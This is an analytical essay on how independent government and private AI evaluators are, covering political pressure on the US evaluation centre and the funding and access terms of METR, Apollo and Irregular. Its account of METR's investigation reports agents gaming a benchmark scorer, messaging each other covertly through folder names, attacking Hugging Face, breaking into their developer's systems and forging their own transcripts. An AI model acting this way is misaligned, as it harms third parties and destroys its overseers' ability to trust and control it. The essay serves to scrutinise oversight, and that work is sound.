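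Singapore placed its institute in a university, where researchers are used to publishing under their own names. The government funds it, partly through an agency that both regulates and promotes the country's digital industry. A university post may protect researchers when a minister dislikes their work, but it protects them less when they need their next government grant.

Canada put its institute in the ministry responsible for industry, but sends part of the research money through CIFAR, an independent research charity. This gives ministers less direct influence over which research projects are chosen, though not over the government's own tests. Japan's institute is part of an agency under the economy ministry, and several ministries help guide it.

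None of these four arrangements is publicly known to have faced a test like the dismissal at BLS or the blocked vaccine study at the CDC. An institute's place in government alone can't show whether it would publish a result that its government badly wanted to keep quiet.

### What the international network advises

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which these institutes belong, published its first best-practice document in 2026. The document is for third parties that run automated tests, in which software marks a model's answers. It sensibly advises evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start, record every change to the test, and keep complete logs of the model's answers. It also advises them to tune the test on one set of questions and report results from another, so that they can't keep adjusting the test until they like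 the score.

An outsider with access to these records could more easily spot a rigged test. But the document doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it has no rules on conflicts of interest, who should pay the evaluator, or whether a developer may see or edit a report. It calls preregistration good practice only in its glossary, which defines the term as approving the experiments and draft reports before the evaluator receives the model. It doesn't recommend publishing the plan, which would let readers notice a missing result.

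Some of the network's advice could bias evaluators' results towards the developer's. To check that a model is running properly, the network suggests comparing early results with the developer's own scores or other published ones, and investigating large differences. This is reasonable because faulty set-ups are common, but an evaluator who looks for mistakes only when the scores differ will miss errors that bring its results into line with the developer's.

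The members have gone a little further in separate essays, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods while withholding dangerous details, such as material on chemical weapons. Under this approach, which it calls "selective disclosure", readers would still get the main finding. INESIA advises evaluators with little money to begin by asking what decision a test will inform, and for whom. If they published the answer, readers would know who the test was meant to inform.

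### What a government home gives an evaluator

The best reason to put an evaluator inside government is that some tests need secret knowledge. Checking whether a model gives correct advice on making a nerve agent requires knowing the correct answer, which governments have good reason not to share with a private firm. UK AISI works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and some of its roughly 100 staff came from the intelligence agencies. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States allowed to test it, and it published findings within six days of the announcement.

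Outsiders can't easily check secret expertise, however. If the institute reports that a model gives little help with making a weapon, an independent chemist can't repeat the test without the questions and the marking scheme. The public has to trust the people who wrote them, some of whom may return to an intelligence agency.

Voluntary access can get an evaluator more help than the EU's legal powers can. A company that has chosen to cooperate may lend its engineers, explain odd results and switch off safeguards for a test, whereas a company under investigation has good reason to respond through lawyers and provide only what the law requires. The AI Office has not had its powers long enough to show how much this matters. However, an evaluator that relies on cooperation has to stay on good terms with the company, and it may soften a report to do so, even if nobody asks it to.

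Governments are also customers of AI developers. The British state wants to use AI across the civil service and in defence. The Cabinet Office leads the civil service effort and also houses UK AISI, which tests the models. If UK AISI found a serious flaw in a model that thousands of officials already relied on, the finding would embarrass its own department as well as the developer.

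## What happened to the US evaluation centre?

The US centre has had three names since 2023 and had three heads between April and July 2026. No statute sets out its duties, so the commerce secretary could rename it and change its priorities without asking Congress. Much of the reporting on how the White House treated it in 2026 relies on anonymous officials. For each main event, the table lists the control point involved and how outsiders know about the event.

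| Date | Event | Control point | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The commerce secretary renames the institute CAISI and sets new priorities | Choice of what to test | Public announcement |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns leaves after four days as director | Staffing | His exit is public; the reason comes from press reports |
| May 2026 | A notice about testing agreements with three companies disappears from the website | Access to the model | The notice is gone; unnamed sources say who ordered this |
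| June 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Clearance and timing | Unnamed sources |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | Interpretation | Public record |
| July 2026 | Chris Fall resigns and the head of NIST fills in | Staffing | The department confirmed it |
| July 2026 | A report on a Chinese model leaves out censorship | Choice of what to test, or clearance | The report itself |
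| August 2026 | The Commerce Department deletes safeguards against political interference from its science policy | Clearance and test design | The published policy |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | None | Public record |
| November 2026 | The press reports that staff must informally answer to a White House office | Possibly all seven | Two unnamed former officials |

### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

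The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST, which works on measurement and voluntary standards but does not regulate. A consortium with about 200 industry partners followed in 2024 so that companies and universities could advise on measurement, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their models.

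The institute soon published two reports on unreleased American models, both written with its British counterpart. The first, in November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second, that December, OpenAI's o1. As of 24 November 2026, the centre's list of its work on NIST's website included no later report devoted to an American model.

Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks and on adversaries' AI. A month later the White House, in its AI Action Plan, asked CAISI to study how much Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI released its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025.

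Slides that NIST (2026) presented on 27 March 2026 list five focus areas for CAISI:

- supporting the spread and adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- shaping the international environment to support the adoption of US AI
- tracking competition between the United States and China
- supporting the secure deployment of US AI
- protecting US AI from adversaries

An evaluator with these aims has a stake in the results. A damaging report makes American AI harder to sell abroad if it covers an American model and easier if it covers a Chinese one. The aims would matter even if CAISI's staff were entirely honest, because a manager who has room for one more report this quarter, and asks which would best serve the five areas, will often choose one on a Chinese model.

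Secure deployment does give CAISI a reason to look for flaws in American models, and according to the slides, it tests them. By March it had agreements with three leading developers. These gave it privileged access to models before and after release, and waived the companies' terms of service so that its testers could try to break the safeguards. But the agreements also provided for "confidential sharing of evaluation results", so that developers could improve their safeguards.

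This offers an innocent explanation for the lopsided record. The Chinese models that CAISI reports on are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and CAISI needs no permission to test them and owes nobody confidentiality. It gets results on unreleased American models through a private agreement. Readers still lose information. In the worked example, a missing report was a bad sign because the evaluator would have published a favourable one. But if CAISI keeps quiet about American models whatever it finds, readers can learn almost nothing about them from its silence.

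### Two directors in three months

Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. Some officials connected his removal with the administration's feud with the company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story that ran in Hindustan Times.

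The feud seems a likelier explanation than a legitimate concern about a conflict of interest, though the public evidence isn't conclusive. CAISI tests Anthropic's models, and a reasonable outsider might doubt whether a former employee could judge them fairly, especially if he still owned shares. But governments usually deal with that by making the person sell the shares and stay out of decisions about the company. The British institute's chief technology officer came from OpenAI and has kept her job. It would also be odd for the White House to discover a disqualifying conflict in the first week, since Burns's career was public knowledge.

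Fall took over about a week after the Post's story. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had more recently advised the deputy commerce secretary. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, confirmed that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

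Bennet also reports a department official's statement that everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was interim. That is plausible, given how quickly the department had to replace Burns, but the article doesn't name the official. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that public reporting indicates the White House ousted Fall as well as Burns (Khanna, 2026). However, MeriTalk, Bennet and *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) all describe a resignation and don't report that anyone forced Fall out.

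In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the Associated Press found Raman still filling in. An acting head can withstand political pressure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had one for a year and kept publishing numbers that the White House disliked. But the bureau's reports were due on a public schedule. CAISI's reports come out when somebody decides to release them, so much more depends on who is in charge and how secure they feel in a job that one previous director held for less than a week.

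The centre is also short of money. The Associated Press gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million and the British institute's at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer's figure for the centre is higher because it includes half of a $10 million loan that a government technology fund is paying out over two years, so about a third of the centre's 2026 funding was temporary.

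CAISI's small budget can explain some of what might look like suppression. Transformer noted that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable mention several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff and probably just found more, although it is possible that someone kept CAISI's discoveries out.

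OpenAI has asked the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities. Companies rarely lobby for a stronger inspector, and the request may well have been sincere. But OpenAI already had a good relationship with CAISI, and the alternative in June 2026 was testing led by security agencies, which might have delayed the company's releases.

### The June order and the halt

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gives the main work on frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the commerce secretary, who takes part through NIST's director. This was a demotion for CAISI, which until then had chaired the taskforce in which the NSA, CISA and other agencies tested models for national security risks.

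The order also calls for a classified process to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers, as the Republican senator Ted Budd noted in a U.S. Senate letter of 26 June 2026. This gives an intelligence agency control over the release of some of the most important test results in the country. Trump did this in a published order, and there are decent arguments for it, since a detailed account of which model is best at breaking into power stations could help attackers.

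A week after the order, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. White House officials had also told it to take down a May announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The Journal attributed both claims to "people familiar with the matter". In response, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the halt, but said that the entire administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

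Budd and Khanna both mention the halt in their letters, but they cite press reports, so the letters aren't independent confirmation. The disappearance of the announcement is easier to verify. Transformer attributes the removal to the Commerce Department and says the department gave no explanation. CAISI may have kept its access to all three companies' models, since removing a web page doesn't cancel an agreement. But outsiders lost a public record of whose models CAISI could test, which they need to notice when a report is missing.

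Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more say over model evaluation, and some thought the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI already did. If they were right, the halt had more to do with a dispute over responsibility for evaluation than with any result. The Journal's sources didn't allege that CAISI had found something embarrassing. Whatever the reason for the halt, people would have learned equally little from CAISI about whether a new American model was safe.

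### The department that restricted Anthropic's models

Three days after the Journal's story, CAISI's parent department acted against one of the companies whose models CAISI tests. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the rest of the restrictions on 30 June.

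Five Democratic senators described these events in a U.S. Senate letter of 3 August 2026. They wrote that the department had cited an undisclosed national security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). They accepted that the concern might be real but objected to the secrecy, and asked which agencies, including CAISI, evaluate a model's risks and decide on restrictions.

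Transformer's account suggests that CAISI had very little influence on the decision. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the decision came out of a struggle for influence among people with access to the president, including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

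Even so, the episode shows why the evaluator's position inside the department is awkward. If CAISI had published a finding that the jailbreak was trivial, it would have undercut its own secretary during a dispute with the company, while a finding that the jailbreak was serious would have looked like an attempt to defend him. A body outside the department could have published either result and drawn less suspicion. There is no evidence that anyone pressed CAISI to word a conclusion either way. But because it published nothing on the question, neither Anthropic nor its customers could use the government's tests as grounds for challenging or accepting the order.

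Withholding results can therefore harm a developer as well as protect one. Most worries about the centre assume that the White House would want to hide bad news about American companies. That assumption is generally fair, but it is less safe when the White House is feuding with the company.

### Has the centre stopped publishing?

The centre had not stopped publishing research altogether in November 2026, when the Associated Press wrote that it "has stopped publishing its research". The claim is closer to the truth for reports on particular models, and the dates differ by type of publication.

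| Type of publication | Most recent example by 24 November 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Report devoted to an American model | OpenAI's o1, with UK AISI | December 2024 |
| Report on a Chinese model | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | After 14 August 2026 and apparently before 16 October |
| Guidance for developers | Handling incidents in training and testing | 16 October 2026 |

Public reports devoted to American models had therefore stopped before Trump's second term began, and long before Cairncross's reported instruction. American models still appear in the reports on Chinese models, but only for comparison.

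Any pause in CAISI's reports on Chinese models was temporary. CAISI published one on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. The next, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), came out on 17 July, nine days after CAISI finished the work. Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A report on GLM-5.3 followed. It has no date on NIST's list, but it appears below the October guidance, and Z.ai released the model on 14 August.

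It is unclear what this implies about the halt. GLM-5.2 only came out on 16 June, so CAISI may have had no Chinese report to hold back in the first weeks. By mid-July officials might have lifted the instruction or exempted Chinese models from it, or they might never have applied it to those models. An exemption would be the most worrying of these possibilities, because a government that publishes tests of foreign products but withholds tests of its own companies' products is advertising for its companies, even if every published number is right.

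The lack of a new model report in the autumn also doesn't prove that officials had imposed another halt. The centre has never promised monthly reports, and there had been gaps of several months before. Without a release calendar, outsiders can't tell whether a report is late.

Some reports have also become narrower. NIST describes the full GLM-5.2 report as covering the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, but doesn't list censorship, which CAISI was supposed to study under the AI Action Plan. This omission was Khanna's main complaint about publication in his letter of 13 August. He asked why officials had blocked model assessments, and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

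Censorship results would have given the administration plenty to use against China, so a simple wish for such material doesn't explain their omission. CAISI may have dropped the tests because they took staff away from cybersecurity, or it may have run them and withheld the results, and outsiders can't tell which. The first would be a change in CAISI's agenda, while the second would mean that someone used clearance to remove a finding.

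Congress's questions also began before August, the start date the Associated Press gives. In June, Budd asked that the White House let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that public findings help American researchers and businesses, and that CAISI's reports had warned people against using insecure Chinese models. His letter is evidence that concern about the halt wasn't confined to Democrats.

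The guidance of 16 October covers AI agents that break out of the limits their operators have set. The centre wrote it with the NSA and CISA, and it contains ten voluntary practices, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Some are quite demanding, such as using independent external auditors and assuming that agents will often find and exploit security gaps. In November, NIST published a report on a workshop about AI incidents and said it would update its main advice on responding to them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

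So the centre has been working and publishing some of its work. But guidance is a poor test of whether it can publish unwelcome results, because voluntary advice to a whole industry doesn't reveal that a particular company's model failed a test. Members of NIST's consortium also commented on the October document before it came out, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. That is normal and sensible for technical advice, but it would be a serious problem if companies could comment on their own test results in the same way and have them changed.

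### A new name and a White House office

CAISI's latest renaming seems to have been only a change of wording. At the end of September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). By 30 September, NIST had retitled its main AI page, first published in 2017, *Super intelligence*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one came with no announced change of mission, but it shows how quickly a presidential instruction can change NIST's public documents.

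The more important claim came on 8 November, when the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the conversations and wanted anonymity to protect current staff. The AP didn't identify the office or explain what reporting to it involves, which could be anything from a weekly phone call to submitting drafts for approval. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

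One obvious candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, though the Associated Press doesn't say that the Force is the office in question, and it may not be. Trump announced the Force on 4 October, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and Wiles, and its task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". An evaluator that answered to the Force would be reporting any dangers in American AI models to the people charged with keeping America ahead.

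Some people told the Associated Press that a closer connection would be good for the centre because it could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point. In June the people deciding what to do about Anthropic's models largely ignored the government's own testers, and findings can't protect anyone if nobody in power reads them. Britain's institute also has a direct link to the head of government, because its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. It has more influence than CAISI had and still publishes.

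The argument is weaker on money. Congress sets the centre's regular budget, so the White House can ask for more but can't provide it on its own. Influence also doesn't require an informal reporting line. The White House gets the jobs figures early under written rules, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics still publishes them on schedule. The centre could brief the White House on similar terms. With an informal arrangement, nobody outside can check whether officials are only reading a finding or also editing it, and the officials themselves may not have agreed on what counts as editing.

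### Has anyone interfered with a finding?

Nobody has publicly shown that an official changed a score, rewrote a conclusion or ordered the centre to pass a dangerous model. The critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that findings could be altered or muted, but they don't say that this has happened. Transformer's two sources, also unnamed, said in July that CAISI was continuing its testing and research as before.

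The reported halt in June comes closest to showing interference. If the Journal's sources were right, officials outside the centre used the clearance process to keep assessments from the public, which is interference with publication even if they didn't change the contents. The claim is credible because the story named the official responsible, the White House didn't deny it when given the chance, and a Republican senator took it seriously enough to write a letter about it. However, no document or named witness supports it.

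Most of the other events made interference easier but don't show that it took place. For example, the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy on 19 August 2026 and removed commitments to protect data against suppression, delay or alteration, according to a Senate Banking Committee letter (2026). The revised policy also leaves out independent review of methods. It applies across the department, and a U.S. Senate letter of 14 October 2026 names NIST among the agencies whose data are at risk.

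Both letters are mainly about the Census Bureau and economic statistics, and neither says that anyone has tampered with an AI evaluation. The old policy might not have prevented interference, since it was in force when CAISI reportedly received the order to stop publishing. But a scientist who objects to a delayed report now has one less rule to cite, at a centre that already has an acting director, no fixed release dates and possibly an unofficial channel to the White House.

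Proof of interference may take longer to appear. The fullest account of political pressure on the CDC's weekly report came out more than two years after the pressure began, and relied on internal emails and interviews with the officials involved. So far the questions about the centre have come in letters, which the administration can ignore. Until someone with the power to demand the relevant emails examines them, the lack of proof is only weak evidence that nobody has interfered with the centre's findings.

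## How independent are private AI evaluators from the companies they test?

Private evaluators face pressure mainly from developers. Ministers cannot stop their reports or replace their heads, but developers usually set the terms of access in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues note that this arrangement gives developers substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

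METR, Apollo Research and Irregular all do this kind of work, but on very different terms. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security company. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes controlled simulations that test, among other things, whether people could misuse a model for cyberattacks.

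METR published an unusually full account of the terms under which it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Readers can follow the investigation from invitation to publication and see where OpenAI could affect the result.

### An invitation with seven questions

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them left each other messages in folder names on a shared server. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as intended, because the benchmark contained far more faulty tasks than its designers had wanted. These agents looked for ways to fool the scoring program. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scoring program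 worked.

On 29 July OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions to investigate, and three investigators started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. Two were from METR and one was on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Six of the questions resembled ones that METR had already proposed for incidents of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was the question most likely to shift some of the blame away from OpenAI, but it was a fair one, and METR concluded that the impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat.

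The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix the problem.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It chose them because, it said, agents first took administrator control of the shared server on 26 June and made their last serious attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. This excluded other activity that OpenAI described to a security conference. It said agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

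The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to have much more access than this after a serious incident, so that they can run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### Two days that became six

OpenAI initially gave the investigators two days, about 80 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and part of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 additional transcripts and, late on the final day, the whole board. In its first draft, METR said it couldn't draw confident conclusions.

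OpenAI invited the investigators back for two days in early August, and they used some of that time to check how much they were missing. They searched the transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, and found the agents behind only three. OpenAI later searched harder and found six, so most of the relevant activity was still missing.

METR reported this gap in its second draft. OpenAI then arranged a third visit and provided about 1,200 transcripts, picked by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This time METR could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in its collection.

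The extra time and data changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that some agents had successfully forged parts of their own transcripts, making the record show a false result for a command. It found this in about 7% of the transcripts. The forgeries it saw were small tests and easy to spot, but a report published after the second visit would have omitted them, even though no one had tried to hide anything.

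METR couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers had no access either. METR also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. It had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though it noticed no sign of redaction.

Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model also used for about 5% of the attackers. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacker had submitted malicious code under an innocent label, and Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no case of Sol lying but couldn't rule it out. Running part of the analysis on another company's model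 would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might not have wanted to share its transcripts with a competitor.

### Who pays the evaluator

METR didn't charge OpenAI for the investigation, and it says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It does accept free computing credits from them, and it used about $400,000 worth at OpenAI. Credits are less worrying than cash because METR can't pay salaries with them. But METR also uses free credits for its general research and engineering, so losing them would hurt that work as well as its evaluations.

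Refusing payment from the companies it tests is expensive for an evaluator. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that METR has to compete with AI developers for staff who understand the latest safety research.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for a fair market rate from the parties it works for, until the field develops something better. It won't accept pay that depends on the result, or other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. Any employee with a financial interest in a company has to stay out of that company's evaluation. These rules are sensible and stop a developer from openly paying for a pass, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time.

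Apollo has also become more commercial. In January 2026 it left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, which can make profits but has a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) cited growing market demand for its research and evaluations, and said a separate team would build safety products, starting with software to monitor AI agents. Developers are plausible customers for that software, and an evaluator may hesitate to embarrass a company it hopes to sell to. Keeping the teams separate helps, as long as the people in charge of both don't have to choose between the interests of the two teams.

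Irregular is the most commercial of the three. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and said it already had millions of dollars in annual revenue. It also said it works "side by side" with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit | Public benefit corporation | Company backed by venture capital |
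| Main funding | Donations | Fees and grants | Investment and revenue |
| Terms with developers | No payment, but free computing credits | Generally asks for a market rate | No public terms known |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest; takes no donations from employees of frontier AI companies | No pay tied to results; staff with a financial interest step aside | No public policy known |
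| Publication | Differs by job; companies have often been able to redact non-public information | Decides project by project, starting from the most restricted setting | No public terms known |

Donations let METR operate without the developers' money but make it dependent on donors. It has many, including several foundations and the charity project that gave it its first large sum. METR isn't completely separate from the state evaluators either, since UK AISI is also a donor and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. With so many sources of funding, METR could probably withstand displeasing one of them.

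Some other evaluators would find that harder. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs AI benchmarks, received about $26 million in 2026 from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, the same foundation recommended a grant of almost $2.2 million to Apollo as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI (*Apollo Research General Support*). A donor with that concern is unlikely to press for reassuring results. Any influence it has will probably favour alarming results, or attention to catastrophic risks at the expense of everyday harms such as bias.

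Donors also can't provide access. METR took no money from OpenAI, yet it depended on the company for almost all of its evidence.

### What METR could publish

METR's right to publish has varied from one evaluation to the next. It did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings with outsiders. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* gives this as one reason not to say that METR had "audited" those models. Some later agreements let METR publish but required the company's approval for certain reports.

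In 2025 METR tried a different arrangement. It reviewed a report that Anthropic had written on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR read the passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version, and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked.

METR got more freedom in early 2026, when it assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor edits in response. But each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. It could also leave the project without anyone being told, as long as it left before approving any of that information for the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the project "was not designed to provide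 robust accountability".

Developers' ability to withdraw silently matters most for readers, because when a large developer is missing from the report, they can't tell whether it withdrew after seeing something it disliked, declined to take part, or was never invited.

METR's security rules also keep it from publishing a list of its tests of unreleased models in advance, because they hide even the developer's name. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of security, and the strictest covers these models. At that level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with and when, and they use codenames. METR needs rules like these because a leak could help a competitor and cause METR to lose its access.

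For the Hugging Face investigation, METR secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI sent back comments or cuts four times between 2 and 24 August. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report contained more than a hundred. It also removed some details about how the main model was trained and used.

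METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. A company has an obvious reason to cut details of its training methods, which competitors could copy. The other changes may have made the report fairer or gentler on OpenAI, but readers can't tell which without the earlier drafts.

METR protected its readers by marking where it had paraphrased the agents and by stating at the top that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That statement depends on METR's judgement of what was important. But if OpenAI had cut a major finding, the statement would have been a serious lie, and METR would have lost much of its reputation if anyone had found out.

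OpenAI published its own report the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen it in advance, and checking the report's claims was not part of METR's job. The outside investigators had not confirmed OpenAI's version.

### Wanting to be invited back

OpenAI may have influenced the report most without having to do anything. METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

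METR had described the same pressure after its work with the four companies. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on safety. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. An evaluator that didn't care about being invited back might have left out some of those claims too, since evaluators shouldn't publish accusations they can't defend. But comparing companies on safety is one of the most useful things an outside evaluator could do for the public.

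METR deserves credit for being open about the pressure on it, as few evaluators are. Some readers on the LessWrong forum thought its admissions showed that it was not independent. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and decide whether METR would return. The commenter praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI, saying it had gained good publicity without facing real scrutiny, and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has.

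METR seems to have had some independence from OpenAI. OpenAI twice gave METR more time and data when METR pointed out gaps, and the published report contains many findings that reflect badly on the company. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. It found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. METR also reported that OpenAI approved a restart of its experiments on 7 July, two days after starting a security investigation into the agents' activity, and that agents were sending each other unauthorised messages again by the next day.

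So METR seems to have had a good deal of independence in practice over the questions it was allowed to ask. The commenter's criticism is stronger when it comes to which questions those were. A safety board with subpoena powers would have looked at May and late July, and at whether OpenAI should have restarted the experiments. METR couldn't have done so even if OpenAI had given up its right to redact.

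### How much access is enough?

A test can miss a dangerous ability for fairly mundane reasons. A model's safety filters may block the answers that would reveal it, the evaluator may have no time to fix a faulty set-up, or it may have no way to look inside the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call these missed dangers false negatives and argue that better access reduces them. They distinguish three kinds of access to the model:

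- Black-box access lets the evaluator send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word.
- White-box access lets the evaluator examine everything inside the model and retrain it.

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may be unable to explain it, or may have been trained to refuse. An evaluator who can retrain the model to stop refusing has a better chance of finding out which. If the evaluator has only black-box access, the developer can still help by supplying a version without the usual filters.

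Evaluators also need information and time. An evaluator who knows what the developer has already tested can look for blind spots instead of repeating that work. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some arrangements that Charnock and colleagues describe last more than 20 working days. Better access also reduces false alarms, so a developer with a safe model can benefit from it.

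The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act, asks signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It says that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but doesn't define these terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest that they correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, each of which gives evaluators more information than the one before. On that reading, a developer could offer a brief black-box test and call it appropriate. Charnock and colleagues think this might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, but recommend more access when a model is much more capable than its predecessor.

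AEF-1, a standard that METR helped to develop, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and disclosure in outside evaluations. It requires enough access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This is a good principle because the access required depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator can test whether ordinary users can get round a chatbot's safeguards by using the chatbot, but needs far more access to show that a model isn't concealing an ability. The principle would also help with a narrow investigation like METR's, provided that the evaluator limited its conclusions to match. But it can't make a developer agree to an evaluation of a broader claim.

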